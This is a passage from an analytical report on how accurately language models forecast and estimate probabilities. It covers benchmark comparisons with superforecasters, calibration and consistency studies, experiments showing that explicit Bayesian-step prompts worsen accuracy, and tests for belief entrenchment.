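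A gap between two forecasters can be statistically insignificant because they are equally good or because there isn't enough data to separate them. Here the human data are limited, since the superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the first superforecaster sample and the latest models have no questions in common, so the institute adjusts every score for question difficulty. The institute warns that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and that the systems' confidence intervals overlap so much that the results suggest parity more than an AI lead.

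Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but this is a fair objection to calling the 2024 scores the best that people can do. However, the AI systems also get only one forecast per market question.

The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. In late November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI does at least as well as the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

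### The market price in the prompt

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. This price amounts to a probability, so a forecaster can score well without using any judgement. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by handing the price straight back. ForecastBench now reports scores on the Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0 to 100 on which an uninformed guess gets 50. It is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), so the 0.25 that someone earns by always saying 50% becomes 50. On 11 August 2026 the scores on market questions were:

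| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by copying the price. Without it, they did little better than chance, partly because they lack the search tools that Cassi uses. But three-quarters of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard, many of which may use such tools, also scored no higher than they would have by copying the price.

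Dominus also compared each of 527 entries with the market. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Dominus describes the benchmark as the market price the forecasters were shown, but the scoring uses the price from ten days later, when forecasts were due, so the test is somewhat harsher than described.

Copying the market price can't easily explain the parity between Cassi and the superforecasters. The superforecasters saw the price too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". Cassi and the superforecasters also came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove that a system copied it.

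Scores on the index can mislead when compared across dates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' market score in April as 80.3, against 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, though they had made no new forecasts. Dominus attributed the fall to how the index is scaled, since the whole pool of questions had become harder and this lowered every score.

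Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In its explanations, the system cited market trackers as a main source. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100%, the market's was in the low 90s, and the AI's was below 90% before it rose. The superforecasters were right, but a single case proves little. When an event happens, a forecast of 92% has a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than a forecast of 100%.

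### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

A Metaculus comparison avoids part of the copying problem because its bots can't see the forecasts of the professionals they compete with, though the bots may still find a related market elsewhere. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, and used each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It chose the bots by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get into the team through luck on the shared questions.

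The head-to-head score is based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened, and a negative score means the bots did worse. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored between about −9 and −20, with no steady improvement. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported a score of −0.26 for the summer. If the professionals gave 70% to something that then happened, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 69.8%.

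The professionals have finished ahead every time, but in the two most recent seasons their lead was small enough to be due to chance (the summer p-value was 0.935). This is the best current evidence, since bots and professionals answered the same questions at about the same time, and it agrees with ForecastBench. Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. On 20 August they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

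Individual bots trail the professionals by more than the bot team does. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The best single bot in the spring scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, presumably because some of their errors cancelled out. Adding weak bots lowered the team's score, and in the summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

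The kind of system that reached parity is more elaborate than a chatbot that answers a question once. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several research tools side by side and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus also enters bots that simply give a language model a news summary and a standard prompt, and only one of them finished in the top 20 that spring. Alexander thinks the gap is closing quickly and estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

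### Estimates with no crowd to lean on

No prediction market gives a probability that social media is a main cause of teenage depression, so a model that argues about it has to supply its own prior. A good test of how well models do this needs questions whose answers the tester knows but the model couldn't have read anywhere. Renda, Ross and Andreas made such questions for *OPENESTIMATE* by filtering large datasets on randomly chosen conditions. For example, models have to estimate the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range, or the average funding raised by non-US companies outside the technology sector that have more than ten employees.

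For each of 178 such statistics, a model gave a probability distribution instead of a single figure. Renda and colleagues then drew a few random cases from the real data, such as five patients, and calculated an estimate from only those cases. The table shows how often o4-mini was closer to the truth than the small sample, and how often combining the model's prior with the sample gave a better estimate than the sample alone.

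| Data | Model beats 5 cases | Model beats 30 cases | Model plus 5 cases beats 5 cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and salaries | 37% | 9% | 71% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 70% |
| Health survey | 74% | 38% | 70% |

Overall, a model's prior was about as informative as five cases. That is useful when data are scarce, as the last column shows, but asking five people whether they smoke, for example, wouldn't tell anyone much about how common smoking is. The estimates in which the models expressed more confidence were only slightly more accurate.

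The benefit in the last column came from combining the model's prior with real observations, whose weight was determined by the data. In an explicit probability argument about a disputed question, the model usually makes up the weights as well as the prior. OpenEstimate therefore supports using a model's prior as a starting point to combine with data, but it gives little evidence about calculations in which every input comes from the model.

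*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than that study did, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though the companies have since released stronger ones. It asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health, and jobs, such as what percentage of people from Germany are extremely conscientious. Each answer had to include a 95% interval, a range that the model was 95% sure contained the true value.

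The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Cooke's calibration questions showed that human experts also give ranges that are too narrow, but 95% intervals that miss more than half the time are a severe case of false precision.

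Hobor and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but didn't make them contain the truth significantly more often. A wider interval can still miss the truth if the estimate is far off. For example, widening an interval from 40–42% to 39–43% doesn't help when the true value is 55%. More reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy either. GPT-5.2 was an exception. Its typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium effort, with little further gain at high effort. Some other models scored better at low effort only because they left more of the hard questions unanswered. Hobor and colleagues report that reasoning effort also had little effect on performance in Renda and colleagues' test.

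The models tended to underestimate how common things were in an American health survey. Their median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Averaging several models wouldn't remove this error, because they erred in the same direction. In a small experiment, letting models search the web made their estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled, perhaps because a search for an unpublished statistic returns published figures for a slightly different group.

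A statistical technique called conformal prediction corrected most of the overconfidence. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the questions and measured how far each true value was from the model's estimate, in multiples of the width of the model's interval. If 95% of the true values were within three widths, each new interval would be extended to three widths on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 20% with an interval from 18% to 22%, which is 4 points wide, would then get a corrected interval from 8% to 32%. After this correction, most of the intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

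The correction needs a set of similar questions with known answers. A hospital that uses a model to estimate how common various illnesses are could assemble such a set. Nobody can assemble one for disputed claims about the causes of social trends, so a model's ranges for those claims can't be corrected this way. These results suggest the ranges will be much too narrow.

### Coherence across separate answers

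Coherence is easier to test than accuracy because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. The simplest check uses the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that social media is a main cause of teenage depression. The user then opens a new conversation, asks how likely it is that social media is *not* a main cause, and gets 55%. The two answers add up to 115%, so whatever the right probability is, at least one must be too high by 7.5 percentage points or more.

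It is important to ask for the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't in separate conversations, because a model that gives both in one answer can subtract the first from 100 to get the second. For the same reason, the numbers in an explicit probability argument can be consistent with each other even if the model would have given quite different numbers an hour later.

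*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) introduced a set of such checks. It measured each inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against it, as in the earlier example of the fight. More consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign where scores aren't available. However, the models tested are now outdated, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would perfectly pass the check that compares a claim with its opposite.

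Newer systems seem better at the basic rules of probability. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but that they still sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning. This is one forecaster's impression, not a measurement, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a product he works on.

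A harder check tests a likelihood ratio. In the social media example, the model started at 40% and said that the rise in depression was 2.5 times as likely if the claim was true, which implies a probability of 62.5% after that finding alone. Suppose the model is given the same starting probability and finding in a fresh conversation and asked directly for the new probability. If it answers 45%, the implied ratio is only about 1.2, so at least one of its numbers must be wrong. The check works best with new or invented evidence, because the starting probability can't already include it.

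The order of the evidence shouldn't matter either. Multiplying ratios gives the same result in any order, but a model that reads three findings and then judges the claim directly may be influenced by which came last. Hobor and colleagues cite work by Chlon and colleagues on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. It found that transformers come close to Bayes' rule when averaged over many orderings of the evidence, but violate the martingale property, which rules out predictable shifts in belief, on any one ordering. A user could therefore shuffle the evidence, ask several times and average the answers. If the model instead states a ratio for each finding and a formula multiplies them, order doesn't affect the multiplication, but the ratios may still depend on what the model read first.

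### Conditional forecasts

A likelihood ratio compares two conditional probabilities. Forecasters face a similar task when asked how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander reports in a November 2026 essay that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand what the questions meant. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. A better measurement was then a few months away.

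Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether one event causes another, which is what people care about. For example, the economy may be more likely to do badly after a Democratic win because an already bad economy helped the Democrats win. Alexander suggests that AI systems could estimate many combinations of conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election, and then compare cases that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person to estimate but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

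The institute is testing conditional and causal forecasts on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on repeatedly to see how the outcomes differ. In principle, the same method could score likelihood ratios. If an event follows in 40% of the games with a particular cause and in 20% of the games without it, the correct ratio is 2, and an estimate of 5 is wrong. The real world can't be replayed, so a good result in Freeciv wouldn't show how accurate a model's ratios are for evidence about depression or the origin of a virus.

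### What a forecasting record covers

A good forecasting record supports a new forecast to the extent that the new question resembles the ones already scored. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch gave 7% and Preseen gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on similar base rates and news. He also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement supports, and the systems gave 1% and 2.2% respectively. He decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they went against his views.

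His excuse has some merit, because forecasters with good records on some kinds of question are sometimes wrong on others. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. But anyone can use this excuse to dismiss any forecast they dislike, so it is more convincing if people decide in advance which kinds of question they will trust a system on.

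A system with a strong forecasting record has shown that it can gather evidence and turn it into a sensible probability on elections, interest rates and sports. Some of that skill probably transfers to disputed questions, so it seems reasonable to give its 70% on such a question more weight than a stranger's. How much more is unknown, because nobody can score the answer.

Tournaments score only the final probability, so their results don't show whether a list of likelihood ratios is accurate. The standard Metaculus prompt asks the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes, and then to give a probability. It doesn't ask for ratios. Finding out whether prompts that ask for Bayesian steps produce better forecasts requires separate experiments.

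Even a tournament for explicit probability arguments would be a poor test of the individual likelihood ratios if it scored only the posterior. Suppose two models both start at 50% and consider the same two findings. One assigns them ratios of 4 and 0.5, and the other assigns 2 and 1. Both arrive at 67% and get the same Brier score, although the second finding counts against the claim in the first model's argument and is irrelevant in the other's. A reader could not tell from the scores which ratio for that finding is more accurate.

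## Experiments that ask language models to reason in Bayesian steps

The most direct way to test whether Bayesian steps help a language model forecast is to ask it the same questions with and without an instruction to use them, then compare the scores once the outcomes are known. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, did this as part of a larger test of prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025).

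### Thirty-eight prompts on the same questions

The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024. The questions included whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year and whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. The models' training data ended in July 2024 or earlier, so they couldn't have memorised the outcomes. The prompts included no news, so the models had only the question and what they had learned in training. With 38 prompts, this produced about 14,800 forecasts.

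The control prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. The Bayesian prompt told the model to "start with a prior probability based on historical data or general knowledge", update it with more specific information about the case, and give a new posterior after each piece "using the principle behind Bayes rule". The last posterior was the model's final answer. This is close to a request for an explicit probability argument, although the model didn't have to state its likelihood ratios.

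The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score compared with the control. Positive numbers mean less accurate forecasts.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | 13.4 points |
| Frequency | −0.014 | −0.019 | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 points |
| Step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 | 17.2 points |
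| Bayesian | +0.030 | +0.025 | 19.9 points |
| Five candidate answers | +0.033 | +0.028 | 17.5 points |

Schoenegger and colleagues report that the Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse for all four models. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so a loss of 0.030 would remove most of their advantage. If the prompt had no effect, a result like this would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, even after correcting for the number of prompts tested. The only other prompt with a clear effect in the main analysis told the model to write five candidate answers, criticise them and pick the most promising.

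Two prompts based on past frequencies seemed to help a little. One had the model answer, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" The other had it give "the historical frequency of similar events" and adjust that figure for the particular case. Their benefit was statistically significant only in the simpler analysis, which treated every forecast as a separate piece of evidence. The main analysis accounted for the four models answering the same questions, some much harder than others, and in that analysis the benefit could have been luck.

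With both the base-rate prompt and the Bayesian prompt, the model starts from history and adjusts for the case. The main difference is that the Bayesian prompt requires a series of updates, with a new number after each. The harm therefore probably came from the repeated updating, although the prompts also differ in other wording, and the team tried only one version of each.

### Bolder numbers without better information

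Of the 38 prompts, the Bayesian one produced the boldest forecasts, which were on average 19.9 percentage points from 50%. A perfect forecaster would always say 0% or 100%, so bold forecasts reduce accuracy only when the forecaster doesn't know enough to justify them. Suppose a forecaster picks the right side of 60% of yes-or-no questions. Saying 60% for the favoured side gives an average Brier score of 0.24. Saying 70% gives 0.25, no better than always saying 50%, and saying 80% gives 0.28.

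The Brier score of any forecast can be split into the parts that matter here:

Brier score = 0.25 − lean + distance²

The distance is the gap between the forecast and 50%. The lean is the same gap, positive if the forecast was on the right side of 50% and negative if it was on the wrong side. The score is 0.25 minus the lean plus the squared distance, and lower is better. For a forecast of 70%, the distance is 0.2. If the event happens, the score is 0.25 − 0.2 + 0.04, or 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.04, or 0.49. Moving away from 50% always adds the squared distance to the score, so it improves the average score only if the forecasts are on the right side often enough.

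The averages and spreads that Schoenegger and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of this split. The average squared distance was about 0.036 with the control prompt and 0.063 with the Bayesian prompt. The 0.027 increase accounts for almost all of the lost accuracy, so the average lean must have stayed about the same. The models became bolder but no better at telling which events would happen. The step-by-step prompt also made forecasts bolder, adding about 0.017 to the squared distance, but its Brier scores improved, so most of the extra boldness was in the right direction.

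Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the probabilistic reasoning behind it. Double counting could also explain the result. A model given no news has little specific information to add, so the "new" facts it brings up may already be part of its prior. Counting them again would then push the forecast further from 50%. Someone would have to check the steps the models wrote to tell these explanations apart.

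The prompts may differ in score partly because they shift the model's average forecast. The base-rate and frequency prompts lowered it from 45.3% to about 43%, while the Bayesian prompt raised it to 47.6%. Most questions on forecasting websites resolve as no, so a prompt that lowers a model's forecasts can improve its score without improving its reasoning. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* cites a 2024 study by Pratt and colleagues that found this kind of bias in PaLM 2, an older Google model that appeared accurate because it leaned towards no.

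### An odds prompt written by a forecaster

In a second study on the same 100 questions, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem before they answer. Some prompts combined the more successful ones from the first study, and others came from automatic prompt-writing tools. None reliably improved accuracy, and one that experienced human forecasters had written for ForecastBench reliably reduced it in the main analysis, by 0.023.

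The prompt tells the model to turn the question into a statement and give odds that the statement is true. The model then thinks of two or three other statements that, if true, would make the first more or less likely ("Be creative!"), gives new odds for each case, and settles on a final probability.

The prompt doesn't include an instruction to estimate how likely the other statements are. Suppose a model gives an event a 40% probability, then describes a development that would raise it to 70% but has only a 20% chance of happening. To be consistent, its forecast should be 32.5% if the development doesn't happen, and should stay at 40% overall. If the model instead averages 40% and 70%, its forecast will be 55%. The models may have done this, since the average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while each model's average across all the prompts was between about 41% and 45%.

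The result for the odds prompt is weaker than that for the Bayesian prompt. In the simpler analysis the loss was 0.016, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The odds prompt also tests imagined conditions more than updating on evidence, and AI systems were still poor at conditional forecasts a year later. The reasoning models responded to the prompts much as the others did, which is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to models that answer immediately. But both studies used the same questions, so the second can't show whether the results hold for other questions.

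### Whether it holds for newer models

In June 2025, Metaculus published an experiment with somewhat newer models, which did have access to news. Wilson built a program to search for good forecasting prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts, the program tested them on 112 questions, and Gemini altered and combined the five best to make 25 more. This cycle repeated until there were 100 prompts. The best few were then tested on 230 other questions.

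Most of the questions had no answers yet, so Wilson scored each forecast as if the Metaculus community's probability were the true one. Forecasts more extreme than the community's are therefore penalized. If the community's probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 11.9 points and a forecast of 90% scores -10.3. Always forecasting 50% scores zero, and matching the community on every test question would score 38.8.

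New prompts helped some models. GPT-4.1 went from 15.0 points with Metaculus's standard prompt to 21.5 with the best new one, and the small GPT-4.1-nano went from −6.4 to 11.7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best with the standard prompt. Wilson looked quickly through the results and noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names seemed to do worse than the standard prompt, but advised taking this "with a grain of salt". Such prompts also did worse in a second round, which Metaculus published in May 2026, though the sample was again small.

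The scoring method is another reason for caution, because it rewarded agreement with the crowd, which can be wrong. When Metaculus used the winning GPT-4.1 prompt in a live tournament in autumn 2025, it earned 2.76 points per question, while the standard prompt earned 4.71. The Metaculus experiments therefore slightly strengthen the evidence for the earlier finding but wouldn't support it on their own. Metaculus's evidence on base rates is more encouraging. In its survey of people whose bots had won prizes that autumn, 40% of those in the top 15 said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% in the bottom half.

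### A running record of the evidence

By 2026 the better forecasting systems did much more than answer a prompt once. One is the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which the computer scientist Kevin Murphy describes in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. It searches for information in up to ten steps, and at each step the model updates a short written record of its probability, its level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. The model also has to explain why its probability changed.

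The model reads the record and the latest search results and writes down a probability. Despite the system's name, it doesn't use a formula to calculate that number from the evidence. Murphy calls the process "Bayesian-inspired" and says it isn't Bayesian inference.

To measure how much the record helped, he ran the same search process without it. The test used 400 ForecastBench questions from two dates in autumn 2025, and each forecast was an average of five runs. The scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

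| Model | Without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +1.95 to +4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +1.12 to +3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.86 to 0.00 |

Nearly all the improvement was on market questions, for which the models saw the market price. Without the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on these questions, below the 81.5 it would have scored by copying the price. With the record it scored 84.2. The record may have helped partly by stopping the model from drifting away from the price, which was a good starting point. The Gemini models' five runs also agreed more closely. The typical spread of Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts on a market question fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell by a similar amount. GPT-5.4's spread rose slightly, and its accuracy didn't improve.

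The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the record, because the two versions of the system also had different instructions. Only the instructions for the version with the record told the model to begin with a base rate and to consider how recent and authoritative each source was, and some of the improvement may have come from that advice. Murphy also thinks the record may have helped the models write better searches, but he couldn't test this.

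A smaller experiment suggests that the record preserves most of the important information. One version of the system discarded its older search results and kept only the latest record and the newest findings. It scored 75.1 on 92 questions, compared with 72.7 for the version that kept everything. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that discarding the older results lowered the score.

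The paper follows one forecast in detail, on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 50%, fell to 5% after noting that attempts to rename places usually fail, and rose to 65% after finding that the president had signed an order and Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches found nothing decisive. Just before submitting, it combined two facts it had already noted, that the site used fixed map images and that someone would have to edit them by hand, and dropped to 28%. The site didn't make the change in time, so this run's forecast was much better than the five-run average of 57%.

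These changes would look strange as a series of Bayesian updates. The rise from 5% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of 35. The final drop implies a ratio of about 1 to 5 against, although the model had found no new evidence. It had changed its assessment of how the existing evidence fitted together, which is hard to express as one more ratio in a chain. Someone who had already assigned a ratio to each fact would have had to revise several of them.

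### Multiplying likelihoods that a model estimates

Murphy also tested a more orthodox method, in which the model estimates likelihoods and Bayes' rule gives the probability. He replayed the search results that the system had already found for 80 questions, in the same order.

For each set of search results, Gemini 3 Flash answered two separate questions. It first assumed that the event would happen and rated how typical the evidence was of such a world, from 0 to 10. It then did the same on the assumption that the event wouldn't happen. The ratio came from the two ratings:

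likelihood ratio = (rating if yes + 0.5) ÷ (rating if no + 0.5)

Ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 8.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 2.4. Adding 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite ratio, and the largest possible ratio is 21. The calculation started from the market price if there was one, and otherwise from 50%. It also raised every ratio to a power below 1 to allow for overlapping evidence.

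| Method | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Starting probability, ignoring all the evidence | 63.1 |
| Bayes' rule, rating each set of raw results alone | 63.1 |
| Bayes' rule, with the search query and a summary of earlier evidence | 64.9 |
| Bayes' rule, best version | 65.7 |
| Written record with the model's own judgement | 70.4 |

The best Bayesian version, which also shortened the search results before rating them, improved on the starting probability only a little over a third as much as the model's own judgement did. The Brier score was about 0.136 for the starting probability, 0.117 for the best Bayesian version and 0.088 for the written record. Using the formula therefore worsened the score by about 0.030, by coincidence the same amount as the Bayesian prompt did in the earlier study.

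Murphy's test used real outcomes, unlike Ward Edwards's experiment with an imaginary world, and the ratios were so unreliable that they worked best when heavily discounted. For the best version, the best power to raise them to was 0.35. At that power, the three ratios in the social media argument, which multiply to 10, would have a combined weight of only 2.2, and the 87% would become 60%. The best power was 0.05 for the version that rated raw results alone, and for one other version it was zero, which means ignoring the evidence completely.

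Explicit probability arguments usually get their ratios more simply, by having the model state them. Murphy also tried this, asking for the logarithm of the ratio in a single step. The resulting weights were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction, and every version that used them did worse. This is the most damaging result for explicit probability arguments because it concerns the ratios themselves.

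The size of the gap is uncertain. Murphy chose the best power for each version on the same 80 questions he used to score it, which makes the Bayesian method look more accurate than it is. Other features of the test may have put the method at a disadvantage. Gemini 3 Flash is a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might give better ratings. On questions without a market price, the calculation had to start at 50%, while a model keeping a written record could use a base rate from its own knowledge, so some of the loss may come from poor priors. A rating of how typical the evidence is may also be a poor substitute for its probability.

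### Fitting the numbers to whole cases

The best evidence for explicit Bayesian structure comes from Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Their method, *BIRD*, has a language model name the factors that matter to a decision, then fits a Bayesian model to the language model's judgements of complete cases instead of asking it for ratios one at a time.

Their example is choosing sites for electric charging stations. The model first writes ten sentences about situations that would favour building at a site and ten about situations that would not. It summarises these as factors, each with two or more possible values, and drops any that make no difference, such as the colour of the vehicles. At this stage it hasn't seen a description of any particular site.

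Suppose there are three factors: how busy the road is, how good the electricity connection is, and whether there are other stations nearby. The factors and numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are BIRD's. Every favourable value starts with a probability of 75%, which corresponds to a ratio of 3, so a site with all three advantages has odds of 27:1, or a probability of 96%. The model also rates complete descriptions in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It rates this site "likely", which the method counts as 80%. Because 96% is higher than the rating, the method lowers the ratios until its results are as close as possible to the ratings. The real system does this with 128 randomly chosen combinations of values.

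Suppose the fitted ratios are 2 for a busy road, 1.5 for a good electricity connection and 1.33 for no stations nearby, with the inverse ratios for the opposite values. The three advantages together now give odds of 4:1, or 80%, which matches the rating. If a site is described only as being on a busy highway, the method averages the probabilities for the four possible combinations of the other two factors (80%, 69%, 64% and 50%) and gets 66%. If another site is also described as having a good electricity connection, only the 80% and 69% combinations remain, and the average is 75%.

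Feng and colleagues tested whether BIRD could detect such differences. They took 350 pairs of descriptions in which both supported the same choice, and asked people which supported it more strongly, or whether they were equal. The language models had to give each description a probability without seeing the other. BIRD scored 0.59 on a measure similar to the share of pairs judged correctly. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, scored 0.29, below the 0.33 for random guessing, but it scored 0.54 when it saw both descriptions together and only had to pick one. BIRD was running on Llama models with 70 billion parameters, which score about 0.3 by themselves.

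More of that advantage came from the list of factors than from the exact numbers. With Llama 3.1, the unfitted starting values of 75%, 50% and 25% scored 0.57. Counting the share of factors that favoured the choice, without using ratios, scored 0.53.

When the task was to choose the more likely of two outcomes, the results were mixed. With Llama 3.1, BIRD scored 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points higher than step-by-step reasoning on all three sets of questions. With the older Llama 2, it scored 2.4 points higher on one set and 2.8 and 4.8 points lower on the other two. These comparisons leave out cases in which BIRD couldn't connect the description to any of its factors.

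BIRD guards against hidden bias by choosing the factors before seeing the case, which makes it harder to pick them to suit a conclusion, as in Alexander's war example. Feng and colleagues mention the risk that a model will favour richer neighbourhoods because charging stations are usually built there, and want it to rely on general factors such as accessibility. But a general leaning in the model can affect both the list of factors and the ratings, and BIRD would reproduce it. The test of BIRD's probabilities also measured agreement with people's common sense, not with actual events.

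### Records and ratios

The studies suggest that keeping an orderly record of the evidence can help a model, but multiplying ratios it has made up usually doesn't. In the WorldAtlas example, a written list made it easier to notice how two pieces of evidence fitted together, which was the useful step. In BIRD, most of the advantage came from the list of factors, and giving every favourable value the same ratio of 3 did nearly as well as fitting the numbers to judgements of whole cases. Accuracy fell when models had to update in a series of numerical steps, and Murphy found that the ratios they stated directly often favoured the wrong side.

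The case against the ratios is stronger than the case for the record. Two different experiments, one with models from 2024 and one with a model from the Gemini 3 generation, found losses of a similar size, and the Metaculus results also count against the ratios. The case for the record rests mainly on one paper, in which the record helped two Google models but not GPT-5.4, and the instructions also differed. Stronger models may organise the evidence well enough without being told to, and they may also give better ratios. Neither the ratios nor the record has been tested on questions like the cause of teenage depression, where a model can't start from a market price and nobody will ever score the result.

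Writing out the ratios can also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. Karnofsky argued that stated numbers give critics something to challenge, and even a wrong ratio can do that. But a user who wants the most accurate probability for an event next month has good reason to ask a model for a base rate, the evidence on each side and a single overall judgement, and little reason to ask it to multiply the ratios.

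## Tests for hidden bias on questions that cannot be scored

Researchers can check whether a model reasons consistently even when nobody can check its answer, such as an 87% probability that social media is a main cause of teenage depression. If the model weighs evidence fairly, its probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction or depend on the user's politics. Tests of this kind can only catch a bias that causes some inconsistency.

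### Predictable changes of mind

Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, whatever the evidence shows, should already be more confident today. This is the idea behind the martingale property, which is that a rational reasoner can't expect their next update to raise or lower their confidence on average. Suppose the claim about social media starts at 40%, and a new study has a 50% chance of finding an effect if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The study then has a 32% chance of finding an effect, which would raise the claim's probability to 62.5%, and a 68% chance of not finding one, which would lower it to about 29%. Weighted by their chances, the two updated probabilities average exactly 40%.

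He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. A single update can't violate it, because evidence sometimes does support what one already believes. Over many questions, though, a pattern may appear. The test fits a straight line to the updates:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, and it should be close to zero. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. Suppose a model starts at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on four questions and ends at 15%, 41%, 59% and 85%. The changes are −5, +1, −1 and +5 points, and the slope is 0.14. Each extra 10 points of starting belief goes with a change 1.4 points higher.

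He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions, and others were value-laden claims from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether an AI conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned step by step under three prompts, which made 54 set-ups in all.

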